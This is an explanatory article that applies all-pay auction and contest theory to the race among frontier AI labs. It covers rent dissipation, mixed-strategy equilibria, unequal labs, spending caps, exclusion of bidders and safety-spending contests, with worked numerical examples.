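# All-pay auctions and AI labs: what the theory predicts about compute spending and bids on safety

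## What is an all-pay auction, and why compare AI labs to bidders in one?

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid, but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Economists use it mostly to model situations that aren't ordinarily called auctions. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, list lobbying, research races, political campaigns and job promotions among its uses. In each of these, whoever puts in the most effort wins, and everyone else gets nothing for their effort. Writers on artificial intelligence have applied the same model to the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies spend heavily on chips and data centres in the hope of getting ahead of one another.

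### A hundred dollars and two envelopes

Mike Munger, a political scientist at Duke University, runs a simple all-pay auction with students, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank. He offers $100 to the highest bidder. Each student puts a cash bid in an envelope, and Munger keeps all the cash no matter who wins.

Suppose two students play, and their envelopes hold $30 and $31. The higher bidder receives $100 and gains $69, the other student loses $30, and Munger collects $61. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, where only the winner pays, the higher bidder would still gain $69, but the other student would keep the $30 and Munger would collect $31. The two rules differ only in how they treat the loser, but that changes how a sensible person bids. A $95 bid carries no risk in the ordinary auction, because a losing bidder pays nothing, but in Munger's game a student who bids $95 against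 $96 loses $95.

To work out how much a student should bid, economists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each bidder, such that no bidder could do better by changing only its own. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) goes through the cases and shows that no pair of fixed bids is an equilibrium. If both students bid $30 and a tie splits the prize, either one gains by adding a dollar and taking all of it. If the bids are $30 and $31, the loser would have done better with an empty envelope. But if the loser submits an empty envelope, the other student needs to bid only $1 to win, and the loser would then do better by bidding $2 and winning.

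The bidding settles if the students use a mixed strategy, which means choosing a bid at random from a fixed distribution so that rivals cannot predict it. If two students both value the prize at $100, each draws an amount between zero and $100, with every amount equally likely. A bid of $30 then wins 30% of the time and breaks even on average. Companies need not literally choose their spending at random, because the randomness stands for whatever rivals cannot foresee. Under this model, companies with the same prospects and the same strategy will end up spending quite different sums.

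All of this assumes complete information, meaning that every bidder knows every other bidder's value of winning and costs (though not the bid itself). A bidder that pays half as much for each unit of effort behaves like one that values the prize twice as highly, so a "strong" bidder in this literature may either value the prize more or be more capable. Under incomplete information, each bidder knows its own value and costs but has only beliefs about the others'. Theorists were slow to study the harder version of this case, in which bidders' beliefs about one another differ. According to *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions* (1996), the few earlier papers that treated the model as an auction either assumed complete information or gave all bidders the same beliefs about one another.

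Rent dissipation is the share of the prize's value that bidders together spend trying to win it. If two students bid $30 and $31 for the $100 prize, it is 61%. If they bid $60 and $61, it would be 121%, and Munger would profit at their expense. If two equally placed students play the equilibrium many times, it averages 100%, and neither makes a profit on average.

### From lobbying to research races

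The term comes from the study of monopoly. A "rent" is income above what competition would allow, such as the extra profit from an exclusive government licence. The economist Gordon Tullock observed in 1967 that firms will use up real resources to obtain one. Later economists assumed that competition among lobbyists would push their total spending up to the full value of the rent. This was convenient because data on lobbying spending are scarce, and if spending always equals the rent, an economist can calculate the waste from the monopoly's profits.

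Tullock (2001), in *Efficient Rent Seeking*, an essay first published in 1980, objected that contenders need not spend the whole rent. In Tullock's game, the higher bidder is more likely to win but not certain to. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, set out the rule that a bidder's chance of winning is its bid raised to some power R, divided by the sum of all the bids raised to that power. Economists call any rule that turns everyone's spending into chances of winning a contest success function. With bids of $30 and $31 and R equal to 1, the lower bidder still wins 49% of the time. With R equal to 100, that chance falls to about 4%. As R grows without limit, it falls to zero and the game becomes an all-pay auction, which is the extreme case of a contest, with no luck involved. Luck makes a large difference to total spending. When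 R is 1, two equal rivals each spend a quarter of the prize's value, so together they spend only half of it.

For high values of R, Tullock's arithmetic seemed to produce the opposite result, with rivals together spending more than the prize was worth. Lockard and Tullock (2001), in *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, still treated it as an unsolved paradox that total spending could come to "much less than the prize or much more". By then Baye and colleagues had shown that, at least with two players, average total spending in any equilibrium is at most the value of the prize. The usual calculation for R equal to 3 has the two rivals spending 150% of the prize between them, so each would expect a loss. But a bidder who expects a loss can bid zero instead, so the calculation does not describe an equilibrium.

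In 1986 the economist Partha Dasgupta applied the model, previously used for lobbying, to competition in research and development, and Baye and colleagues cite his work as the source of this application. A year later Hillman and Samet proved that complete dissipation does not require many contenders. Whether two equal contenders take part or twenty, their bids add up on average to the value of the prize. This result matters most for AI, where only a handful of companies can afford to compete. Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, then dropped the assumption that everyone values the prize equally and reached a very different result. Contenders with low values tend to stay out, and spending can remain low relative to the prize. Anyone who applies the model to AI companies has to decide which of these two cases they resemble more.

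### The race for general AI as an auction

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains models at the limit of what is currently possible. It pays for compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models) and then trains a model for months before it can compare the result with its rivals' models. Those rivals make their own spending commitments in the meantime. A lab whose model comes second gets no refund from its suppliers. In auction terms, the lab is a bidder, its bid is what it spends on compute and capabilities, and the prize is what the leader gains over a loser. The money goes to chipmakers, builders and power companies rather than to an auctioneer.

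People often go further and use the comparison to forecast how much the labs will spend. They argue that the first company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, will take nearly all the profit, and the others will have spent their money for nothing. On this view, the race is an all-pay auction, and since bidders in an all-pay auction together spend as much as the prize is worth, the labs will too. If AGI were worth ten trillion dollars to the winner, the labs would together spend about ten trillion dollars. The argument is attractive because it needs only the value of the prize to estimate everybody's spending, and the old assumption appealed to students of lobbying for the same reason.

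Even if the forecast were right, the money would not necessarily be wasted. Lobbying for a licence produces nothing, but a data centre produces models that people use, even when its owner comes second. Full dissipation would mean that the labs together earn nothing from the race, so they invest more than is best for them as a group. Whether they also invest more than is best for society depends on benefits to users and harms to everyone else, neither of which appears in the labs' accounts.

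The forecast also assumes that one lab takes the whole prize. Hillman and Samet limit their model to prizes that the winner secures in full, and distinguish it from political bargaining, in which competing groups each get something. But AI labs in second and third place sell their services too. If the leader stood to earn five trillion dollars and a follower three trillion, the prize in the auction sense would be the difference, two trillion. A forecast based on the leader's whole income, or on the value of AGI to the world, would be far too high.

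Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, doubts that there is a clear prize of any size. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) argues that going fast is not clearly good for those who do it, even on selfish grounds. Grace grants that the labs look and talk like racers, and compares the position to watching a group of champions hard at play and denying that this is a chess tournament. The definition of the prize partly answers this doubt. Because the prize is the difference between winning and losing, a lab may bid for something it would rather nobody had, if seeing a rival get it first would be worse. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 economics paper, models a similar case in which firms race once the market passes a critical size, even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. But if labs are not really worse off when a rival wins, this answer fails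 and Grace's doubt applies in full.

The biggest spender also has to win. If a cheaper training method or one good idea can beat a larger budget, the race is closer to Tullock's game than to the all-pay auction, and total spending may fall well short of the prize. Losers must also be unable to recover their bids. Chips that trained the second-best model can go on to serve customers or train the next one, so only the spending a lab can't recover counts as its bid. The labs must also be about equally strong and know it, or Hillman and Riley's result applies instead. Hillman and Samet add that total spending falls below the prize when contenders dislike risk or must spend a minimum amount to take part. Anyone who trains a frontier model surely faces such a minimum.

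Timing is a less serious problem for the comparison than it looks. Bidders in an all-pay auction all commit at once, whereas labs spend over years while watching each other. That is more like a war of attrition, in which contenders keep paying until all but one have dropped out, and the winner pays only as much as the last rival to leave. Hillman and Samet note that when contenders are equal and fully informed, total spending in a war of attrition equals the value of the prize on average, as it does in the all-pay auction. But a single contender in a war of attrition can spend more than the prize is worth, which no bidder does in the all-pay equilibrium.

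### Using the rule on purpose

Nobody designed the race for AGI, but a regulator or a seller of compute could deliberately adopt the all-pay rule to get labs to spend more on safety. A regulator might, for instance, reserve a valuable privilege for the lab with the safest model. Each lab's bid would then be a safety bid, meaning the money or compute it spends on making its model safer in order to win the privilege, and the labs that missed out would already have done their safety work. A seller of compute might instead charge every lab its bid but give access only to the highest bidder. Those bids would be payments to the seller, and they would do nothing for safety unless the terms of sale tied them to it.

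Having labs bid with safety spending has some appeal because a lab that loses still has a safer model than it would otherwise have had. When labs bid with compute and capability spending, the losers' bids make the race look wasteful. Baye and colleagues give an early example of how much depends on who benefits from the bids. Several firms and a consumer group lobby a regulator over the running of a public utility, and whoever lobbies hardest wins. If the lobbying takes the form of bribes, a selfish regulator does best when only one firm bids against the consumer group. A regulator who wanted safety bids would presumably want as many labs as possible to bid.

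A reward for the highest safety bid works only if someone can tell which bid is highest. A lab's safety spending is much harder to count than the cash in Munger's envelopes, since a lab can relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. A regulator who rewards measured safety instead of spending has to trust the measurement. Labs will also weigh the reward against the prize for capability. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, so safety work slows them down. A lab in that position will bid seriously for a safety reward only if the reward makes up for the lost speed.

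A safety contest could also spread bids unevenly across labs. Hillman and Samet find that as the number of contenders grows, each shifts towards smaller bids, and Hillman and Riley find that weak contenders tend not to bid at all. The bids could therefore add up to a fairly large total while the lab least able to make its model safe spends nothing extra. If one unsafe model is enough to do serious harm, the regulator should care more about the lowest bid than about the total.

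## How much would identical, fully informed labs spend?

Suppose three labs bid for a $90 billion prize by spending on compute and capabilities. The labs are identical, all know it, and none minds risk. Each decides once how much to spend, without seeing its rivals' decisions. This version of the model has an exact solution and is the source of the forecast that labs will together spend what the prize is worth.

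### Why the labs can't settle on fixed budgets

The two students had no stable pair of bids, and Hillman and Samet show that the same holds for any number of contenders. A lab that spends something, but less than the highest bidder, is sure to lose and would do better to spend nothing. In a stable set of bids, all the labs that spend anything would therefore have to spend the same amount, but then any of them could win outright by adding a little. If only one lab spends, it could cut its budget and still win. If nobody spends anything, a few dollars would win $90 billion.

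So the labs have to randomise, as the students did, and for the same reason they can't favour any exact amount. If each lab spent exactly $20 billion one time in ten, a rival would never choose that amount, because a slightly larger bid would win noticeably more often. In equilibrium the labs spread their bids smoothly over a range.

### From indifference to a total of $90 billion

Write v for the value of the prize, n for the number of labs, and F(x) for the probability that a lab spends x or less. A lab that spends x wins if all n − 1 rivals spend less, which happens with probability F(x)^(n−1). Its expected profit is therefore

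F(x)^(n−1) × v − x.

A lab will choose at random among several amounts only if it expects the same profit from each of them. Otherwise it would drop the worse ones. So this expression must take the same value for every amount the labs might spend. One of those amounts is zero, or something very close to it, because a lab making the lowest possible bid is sure to lose and won't pay for the privilege. Spending nothing brings a profit of zero, so every other bid in the range must also bring zero on average. That gives F(x)^(n−1) × v = x, or

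F(x) = (x/v)^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and v.

With three labs and a prize worth $90 billion, the probability F(x) that a lab spends $x billion or less is the square root of x/90. Each lab spends $10 billion or less a third of the time, and $40 billion or less two thirds of the time. A lab that spends $40 billion beats any one rival with probability 2/3 and both with probability 4/9. Its expected winnings are 4/9 of $90 billion, or $40 billion, so it breaks even on average. A bid above $90 billion would lose money even if it won. Hillman and Samet prove that this is the only equilibrium in which all contenders use the same strategy.

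The average bid follows by integration:

∫ x F′(x) dx = (1/(n−1)) × v^(−1/(n−1)) × ∫ x^(1/(n−1)) dx = v/n,

with both integrals running from 0 to v. Each of the three labs spends $30 billion on average, and together they spend $90 billion. In a 1990 working paper, Baye and colleagues reach the total without any calculus. The labs' combined profit is the prize minus their combined spending. If each lab expects a profit of zero, the combined profit is zero too, and expected spending must equal the prize.

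Labs make zero profit on average, but the winner still ends up far ahead of the losers. *Mergers and Collusion in All-Pay Auctions and Crowdsourcing Contests* (Lev, Polukarov and colleagues, 2013) calculates the expected top bid. If each lab spends less than x with probability F(x), all n labs do so with probability F(x)^n, so the highest bid averages n/(2n−1) times the prize. For three labs competing for $90 billion, that is $54 billion. The two losers spend an average of $18 billion each. The winner makes an average profit of $36 billion, equal to the losers' combined loss.

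With a prize of $90 billion, the formulas give these figures for different numbers of labs:

| Labs | Average bid ($bn) | Expected total ($bn) | Expected top bid ($bn) | Expected spending by losers ($bn) | Chance that a given lab bids under $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 1% |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 54 | 36 | 11% |
| 5 | 18 | 90 | 50 | 40 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 47 | 43 | 61% |

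Extra labs mostly add tiny bids, and mergers have the opposite effect. If two of the three labs merged openly, the two remaining bidders would spend $45 billion each on average. The average total would stay at $90 billion, and the average top bid would rise from $54 billion to $60 billion. A regulator who blocked the merger would therefore not reduce average total compute spending in this model.

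Lewenberg, Lev and colleagues (2017) ask in *Agent Failures in All-Pay Auctions* why anyone would enter a race with an expected profit of zero. A lab that expects to break even is no worse off than if it stayed out, so entering is at least consistent with self-interest. They find a stronger reason in the chance that rivals fail to turn up. If each of the three labs has an independent 10% chance of dropping out before it bids, their formula gives a lab that competes an expected profit of $0.9 billion, and expected total spending falls to about $87 billion. That profit is small for such a large gamble, and it disappears if at least two labs are certain to compete.

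A minimum cost of entry also has only a modest effect on the total. Suppose no lab can compete for less than $10 billion. Each lab then stays out a third of the time, and one time in 27 nobody competes and the prize goes unclaimed. The expected total is again about $87 billion. Hillman and Samet show that even with a very large number of contenders, the expected total falls short of the prize only by the minimum outlay, here $10 billion.

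### How a race can cost more than the prize

The $90 billion is an average over many imagined races, and total spending in any single race may be far from it. With two labs, each is equally likely to bid any amount between zero and $90 billion. Their bids are as likely to total $20 billion less than the prize as $20 billion more, and the same holds for any other gap, so together they spend more than the prize half the time. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1997), in *The Incidence of Overdissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests*, calculate that this probability is 48% for three labs and falls only to about 44% as the number of labs grows.

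No lab makes a mistake in these races. Each spends less than $90 billion and breaks even on average, but their separate bids sometimes add up to more than the prize. Hillman and Long (2017) write in *Rent Seeking* that contenders spend more than a prize is worth only out of emotion or some kind of irrationality. That is true of the expected total, but not of the total in a single race. If three labs spent $120 billion on a $90 billion prize, an observer couldn't conclude that they had acted emotionally or irrationally. Low spending wouldn't show that they were holding back either, since the three labs together spend less than half the prize in nearly a fifth of races.

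The randomness in the model stands for whatever rivals can't foresee, and Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) show one form it could take in *Search Contests*. In their model, each contender pays for one attempt after another, gets a result of random quality each time, and decides when to stop. The best final result wins. Suppose each attempt is a training run that costs $3 billion, and three labs compete for $90 billion without seeing one another's results. In equilibrium, each lab keeps going until it gets a result in the top 10% of what such a run can produce. That takes ten runs on average, so each lab expects to spend $30 billion, and the three together $90 billion. All the labs follow this rule, so their spending differs only because some get such a result sooner than others. Their total expected spending equals the prize only if they can keep searching without limit. If time or chips allow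 only a few runs, the labs keep part of the prize as profit.

### Labs that stay out

So far all the labs have used the same strategy. With two identical labs, that is the only equilibrium. With three or more, Baye and colleagues proved in 1996 that there are infinitely many others. Hillman and Samet had noticed only the equilibria in which some contenders never bid. Baye and colleagues found that a contender can stay out with any probability from zero to one.

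In one of their examples, a third lab spends nothing half the time. Otherwise, it spends at least a quarter of the prize, or $22.5 billion if the prize is $90 billion. The first two labs respond by bidding small amounts less often than they would in the symmetric equilibrium, which makes a modest budget unprofitable for the third lab. If it spent $10 billion, it would beat both rivals only about 5% of the time and lose $5.6 billion on average. The first two labs spend an average of about $32 billion each, and the third spends about $26 billion.

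The total is still $90 billion. Baye and colleagues prove that this holds in every equilibrium if the labs value the prize equally. At least two labs always bid over the whole range from zero to the full value of the prize, which is enough to compete away all the profit. (If one lab is stronger than the others, the total can differ between equilibria.) So a company with the money and talent to compete may stay out without contradicting the model or reducing the total spending it predicts. But the theory doesn't predict which equilibrium the labs will play or which lab will hold back.

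### Does full dissipation mean over-investment?

Rent dissipation is spending relative to the value of the prize, while over-investment is spending above an efficient level, which may be whatever is best for the labs jointly or for society.

If the prize is worth $90 billion however much the labs spend, they would jointly prefer to spend almost nothing. If each spent a token amount and the winner were chosen at random, each would expect to gain nearly $30 billion instead of zero. From the labs' point of view, almost the entire $90 billion is over-investment. But such a deal would be hard to keep, because any lab could win the whole prize by spending slightly more than the others.

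Even a partial deal would be worth a lot to the labs that made it. Lev and colleagues consider two of three bidders who collude in secret while the third bids as usual. The pair does best with a single bid of a quarter of the prize, which is $22.5 billion in the example, and expects a profit of the same amount. Average total spending drops from $90 billion to $52.5 billion. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if every competitor did the same, though for safety rather than savings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

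The fixed-prize assumption matters a great deal here. Ozdenoren and Erkurt point out that it doesn't really hold for AI labs, because a lab's earnings depend on its model's quality and more than one lab can profit. If better models bring in more money for the whole industry, the labs would want to spend a good deal even if they could coordinate perfectly. Only spending beyond that level would be over-investment from their point of view.

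The $90 billion is a real cost to society, since chips and electricity have other uses, but part of it buys something people value. Baye and colleagues allow for this by counting only a share of the bids as waste in their example of firms lobbying over a public utility. For AI labs, the losers' $36 billion, or 40% of the total, would be wasted if users benefited only from the best model and the losers' work was of no use to anyone. That figure is too high if the second-best model also serves customers or forces the leader to charge less, and too low if the winner spent more on beating its rivals than the improvement was worth to users.

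How much the labs ought to spend depends on what the last few billion dollars achieve, so even a good estimate of the waste wouldn't settle it. Suppose the three labs spend $90 billion on compute in total, dissipating the whole prize and making no profit. If the first $40 billion brings society $100 billion in benefits, net of any harms, and the next $50 billion brings only $20 billion more, the best level for society is about $40 billion. The labs then over-invest by $50 billion, even though total benefits exceed total costs. If instead every extra billion, up to a total of $150 billion, brings more than a billion in benefits, the labs are investing too little.

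The two efficient levels can also be far apart. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three frontier labs and finds the common pace of research that is best for them as a group. Gan notes that this isn't the best pace for society, because the labs' joint payoff leaves out what users gain beyond the price they pay and the losses a catastrophe would impose on everyone else. Counting the users' gains would favour more spending, and the outsiders' losses would favour less.

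Waste can also come from how the labs divide up the work. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model with unlimited search, two labs make 30 training runs in total on average, and so do three. But when there are two labs, each keeps searching until it gets a result in the top 7%, rather than the top 10%, and the winning model is better on average. A planner would therefore choose two labs, and each additional lab would duplicate work without improving the winning model. If each lab can make only a few attempts, and outstanding results are rare but enormously valuable, having more labs can be better.

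### What the model can forecast

For identical, fully informed labs, the model predicts that total spending will equal the prize on average and that budgets will be very uneven. One lab might spend $2 billion and another $80 billion, so a large gap between two labs' budgets is weak evidence that one believes in AI more than the other. The model can't predict any particular lab's budget, only probabilities, such as an 18% chance that a given lab spends more than $60 billion. If labs sometimes stay out, even those probabilities depend on which equilibrium the labs are in.

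The model also can't forecast spending without an estimate of the prize. Hillman and Long make a similar point about monopoly profits, where nobody can tell how much of a rent the contenders have used up without knowing both the value of the rent and the amount they spent. For AI labs, the prize is probably harder to estimate than the spending. Inferring from $90 billion of spending that the prize is worth $90 billion would assume that total spending equals the prize, which is the claim that needs testing. Two analysts could use the same model and reach forecasts that differ by a factor of ten because one puts the prize at $500 billion and the other at $5 trillion.

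## What changes when one lab is stronger, or when spending is capped?

Identical labs together spend the full value of the prize on average, however many compete. Real labs have different customers, chip prices and technical leads, and in the complete-information model such differences lower total spending. These differences also make it harder to predict what a spending limit would do.

### When winning is worth more to one lab

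Suppose two labs compete by spending on compute and capabilities, and winning is worth v1 = $100 billion to one and v2 = $60 billion to the other. The weaker lab never spends more than $60 billion, because it would lose money even if it won. The stronger lab can therefore guarantee a win, and a profit of about $40 billion, by spending slightly over $60 billion. It can't expect a higher profit, because it would have to keep all its bids well below $60 billion, and the weaker lab could then outbid it at a profit. The weaker lab expects to break even.

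As before, each lab must expect the same profit from every amount it might spend. If F1(x) and F2(x) are the probabilities that the stronger and the weaker lab spend x or less, then

F2(x) × v1 − x = v1 − v2 and F1(x) × v2 − x = 0.

This gives the equilibrium that Baye and colleagues describe for two unequal bidders:

F1(x) = x/v2 and F2(x) = (v1 − v2 + x)/v1, for x between 0 and v2.

The stronger lab is equally likely to spend any amount from zero to $60 billion, so it spends v2/2 on average, or $30 billion. The weaker lab spends nothing 40% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to spend any amount in the same range. It spends v2²/(2v1) on average, or $18 billion, which brings the expected total to $48 billion. The stronger lab wins 70% of the time, so it expects $70 billion in winnings and a $40 billion profit. The weaker lab wins 30% of the time, so it expects $18 billion in winnings,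 which equals its average spending and leaves it no expected profit.

If winning were worth $100 billion to both labs, each would spend $50 billion on average. When one lab has less to gain, both spend less. The stronger lab cuts its average spending from $50 billion to $30 billion, although it wants the prize as much as before. It only has to bid high enough to keep its rival from making a profit, and that takes less when the rival has less to gain. If the prize became worth $200 billion to the stronger lab, it would still spend $30 billion on average, while the weaker lab's average would fall to $9 billion.

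A third lab that valued winning at less than $60 billion would spend nothing. If it valued winning at exactly $60 billion, there would be many equilibria with different totals. The total is highest, at $48 billion, when only one of the two weaker labs ever bids. If both bid and use the same strategy, the formulas of Baye and colleagues give a total of about $46 billion, so an extra competitor can slightly reduce total spending.

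These results depend on complete information. Kirkegaard (2010), in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests*, studies two bidders whose values are private and could be anything from zero to some maximum. If the two start out equal and one becomes slightly stronger, both spend more.

### Cheaper chips or a technical lead

A lab can also be stronger because it pays less for the same result or because it starts ahead. *All-Pay Contests* (Siegel, 2009) shows how to calculate profits in such cases without solving for the labs' strategies. Each lab chooses a score, here its model's capability, and pays the cost of reaching it, and the lab with the highest score wins.

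A lab's reach is the highest score at which it would not lose money if it won. With a single prize, the threshold is the second-highest reach. A lab's power is the profit it would make if it won with a score equal to the threshold. Siegel proves that each lab's expected profit equals its power, or zero if its power is negative. Much as in the example above, no rival will score above the threshold, so the lab with the highest reach can earn almost its power in profit by scoring slightly above it.

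Suppose winning is worth $60 billion to both labs, but one gets its chips and electricity at a 40% discount. If a lab's score is the market value of the compute it uses, the lab without the discount has a reach of $60 billion. The lab with the discount has a reach of $100 billion, because that much compute costs it only $60 billion. The threshold is $60 billion of compute, which costs the lab with the discount $36 billion, so its expected profit is $24 billion.

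The labs then choose compute exactly as the earlier pair chose spending. On average, the favoured lab uses $30 billion worth and its rival uses $18 billion worth. The formula for unequal costs in *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions* (Vartiainen, 2007) gives the same total of $48 billion. But the favoured lab pays only $18 billion for its compute, so both labs spend the same amount on average while the favoured lab gets two thirds more compute. Anyone who tests the model against company accounts has to decide whether the bid is dollars or computing power.

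Unlike a lab with a chip discount, a lab whose only advantage is a fixed technical lead doesn't profit more from a bigger prize. Suppose the labs pay the same prices, but one already has technology that would cost its rival $20 billion of compute to match. It can reach the threshold by spending $40 billion instead of $60 billion, so it expects a profit of $20 billion. On average, the two labs together spend the other $40 billion of the prize. If the prize doubled to $120 billion, the leader would still expect $20 billion, and total spending would rise to $100 billion. With the chip discount, doubling the prize would double the favoured lab's profit to $48 billion. If the lead is so large that the rival would have to spend the whole prize to catch up, neither lab spends anything.

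One lab may also have the lead while another has the cheaper chips. In one of Siegel's examples, two firms can reach high scores fairly cheaply, while a third starts with an advantage but must spend a lot to reach high scores. The third firm still competes at low scores, although it expects no profit. Its entry changes how much each firm spends but not the expected total spending. More than two labs can therefore be active even when no two are equally strong.

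Siegel also finds that expected profits don't depend on how much a lab pays when it loses, as long as it pays something. If losing labs could resell their chips for half price, they would bid more, and the higher bids would cancel the saving. The method has an important gap when two labs tie for the second-longest reach, because some equilibria can then give a lab far more profit than its power.

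### When a cap raises total spending

A government might cap how much each lab may spend on training compute. Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, find that capping bids in an all-pay auction with two unequal bidders can increase total spending. They note that limits on research and development spending could have the same effect and bring the innovation sooner.

Suppose the cap covers everything spent on the race by the two labs that value winning at $100 billion and $60 billion. If both spend the same amount, each has an even chance of winning.

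| Cap ($bn) | Stronger lab's average spending ($bn) | Weaker lab's average spending ($bn) | Total ($bn) | Stronger lab's chance of winning | Expected profits, stronger and weaker ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 18 | 48 | 70% | 40 and 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 18 | 48 | 70% | 40 and 0 |
| 29 | 29 | 29 | 58 | 50% | 21 and 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 30 and 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% | 45 and 25 |

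A cap of $40 billion changes the labs' bids but not each lab's average bid. Labs that would have bid between $20 billion and $60 billion, or $40 billion on average, now all bid $40 billion. Many bids at the cap are therefore not evidence that it has reduced spending.

Once the cap drops below $30 billion, the weaker lab no longer has a reason to sit out. It can buy an even chance at a $60 billion prize for less than $30 billion, and its rival can't respond by spending more. The stronger lab has to spend up to the cap too, because it would certainly lose if it spent less. With a cap of $29 billion, the weaker lab spends $11 billion more on average than it did without one, while the stronger lab spends only $1 billion less. Total spending falls below its uncapped level only when the cap is under $24 billion.

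The stronger lab would oppose most of these caps because it would lose its advantage. But with a cap below $10 billion, it would expect to gain more than the $40 billion it expects without one, because the savings would outweigh its lower chance of winning. Both labs would then prefer the cap to no cap, though a regulator would have to enforce it.

A cap can also bring in a lab that would otherwise stay out. Suppose a third lab values winning at $54 billion. Without a cap, it spends nothing. Under a cap of $17 billion, it can buy a one-in-three chance of winning, worth $18 billion, so it joins. The three labs then spend a total of $51 billion, whereas the original two would have spent $34 billion under the same cap.

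If the labs are equal, a cap cannot raise their expected total spending. Two labs that both value winning at $60 billion spend an expected total of $60 billion without a cap, and no cap can push the total above that. How ties are broken also matters. *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, by Pastine and Pastine, finds that tightening a cap that already binds always reduces expected total spending if whoever awards the prize favours one contender. Customers who prefer a familiar supplier when two models are equally good might have this effect.

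The effect of a cap also depends on the number of contenders. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, show that caps can't raise total bids in very large contests where each extra unit costs the same. This result offers little reassurance when only a few labs compete. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* shows that a lower cap may raise total spending, depending on how much each contender values winning, but always reduces it when averaged over all the values that might arise. A regulator who has little idea how much each lab stands to gain should therefore expect a lower cap to reduce spending.

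The calculation so far also assumes that no lab can exceed the cap. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, consider caps that bidders can exceed at an extra cost, such as the luxury tax that baseball teams in the United States pay on excess salaries. If the extra cost is the same for both labs, their expected total outlay, including the penalties, stays at $48 billion, but they buy less compute with it. Such a cap would satisfy a regulator who wants labs to buy less compute, but not one who wants them to save money.

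Labs could also get around a limit on training compute by spending more on researchers or data. In their published reply, Che and Gale (2006) show that total costs can rise after all in this case. If the stronger lab relies more on compute, the limit makes a winning model more expensive for it but leaves its rival's costs unchanged. This narrows the gap between them and makes competition fiercer. By the same logic, a limit that mainly hurt the weaker lab would widen the gap and reduce total costs. The effect of a compute limit therefore depends partly on which lab could more easily do without the extra compute.

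### Removing the strongest lab

A government could take one lab out of the race, for example by cutting off its chip supply, instead of limiting every lab. *Rigging the lobbying process* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1993) shows that a politician who wants to collect as much as possible from lobbyists may do best to exclude the one who values the prize most.

If three labs value winning at $100 billion, $60 billion and $54 billion, the third stays out and the other two spend $48 billion in total on average. If the government removes the strongest lab, the remaining two are nearly equal and spend about $51 billion in total on average, even though they value winning much less than the excluded lab did. If the third lab's value were below about $52 billion, removing the strongest lab would reduce total spending.

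A government that wanted less compute spending would do better to remove the runner-up. The strongest lab would then face only the lab with a value of $54 billion, and their expected total spending would be about $42 billion. But this would leave the market even more lopsided, and the calculation ignores what a dominant lab might do with its position.

The exclusion result assumes that the prize must go to the highest bidder. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions* (Gale and Stegeman, 1994) shows that a seller who can change this rule should never shut out the strongest bidder. The seller can instead require that bidder to beat every other bid by a fixed margin. If the margin in the original example were just under $40 billion, the stronger lab would add that amount to its usual bid, and the expected total would rise from $48 billion to nearly $88 billion. Nobody can set such a margin in the race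 for AGI, but a regulator running its own contest could.

Excluding the strongest bidder also requires knowing who that is. Bertoletti (2006), in *A note on the Exclusion Principle*, shows that exclusion doesn't benefit the seller when the seller has the same beliefs about every bidder, provided those beliefs meet a standard technical condition. Even when organisers know who is strongest, exclusion may not work as the theory predicts. Fehr and Schmid, in *Exclusion in the All-Pay Auction*, found in laboratory experiments that excluding the most able bidder was unprofitable even where the theory predicted a gain.

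### A race that only one team enters

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, offer a model made specifically for AI and reach a more extreme conclusion, that only the strongest team will invest at all. They call it an all-pay contest, but winning depends partly on luck. If two teams spend x1 and x2 on research and development, team 1 builds AGI first with probability

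p1 = a1 × x1/(b1 + x1 + x2).

Here a1 is the highest chance of success that team 1's technology allows, and b1 measures how hard the problem is for that team. These two terms make it possible that nobody succeeds. If c1 is the cost of a unit of research as a fraction of the prize, the team's competition coefficient is a1/c1 − b1. A team breaks even when total research by all teams equals its own coefficient, and loses money when the total is higher.

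Suppose AGI is worth $200 billion to whichever team builds it, and b is $25 billion for both. The first team's chance of success is at most 50%, so its coefficient is 0.5 × 200 − 25, or $75 billion. The second team's chance is at most 45%, so its coefficient is $65 billion. Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team wants the highest possible chance of winning and accepts any plan that at least breaks even. The first team therefore spends $75 billion. The second would then lose money on every dollar it spent, so it stays out. The first team's chance of success is 37.5%, which is worth $75 billion on average and just covers its spending.

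The result depends on this unusual objective. A lab whose founders care above all about getting to AGI first might behave like this if its investors asked only to break even, but a company that wanted to maximise profit would spend much less. Naudé and Dimitri show that the weaker team may then enter. If the stronger team maximises profit and the weaker one still maximises its chance of winning, the stronger team spends $9 billion and the weaker one $56 billion. If both maximise profit, they spend about $23 billion and $18 billion respectively.

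Naudé and Dimitri's model predicts a single contender unless several teams have exactly the same coefficient. They see support for it in the small number of serious contenders, which they put at about half a dozen, but an exact tie among that many companies is very unlikely. Ordinary profit-seeking more easily explains why several frontier labs now spend heavily at once, as do Siegel's contests in which different labs have different advantages.

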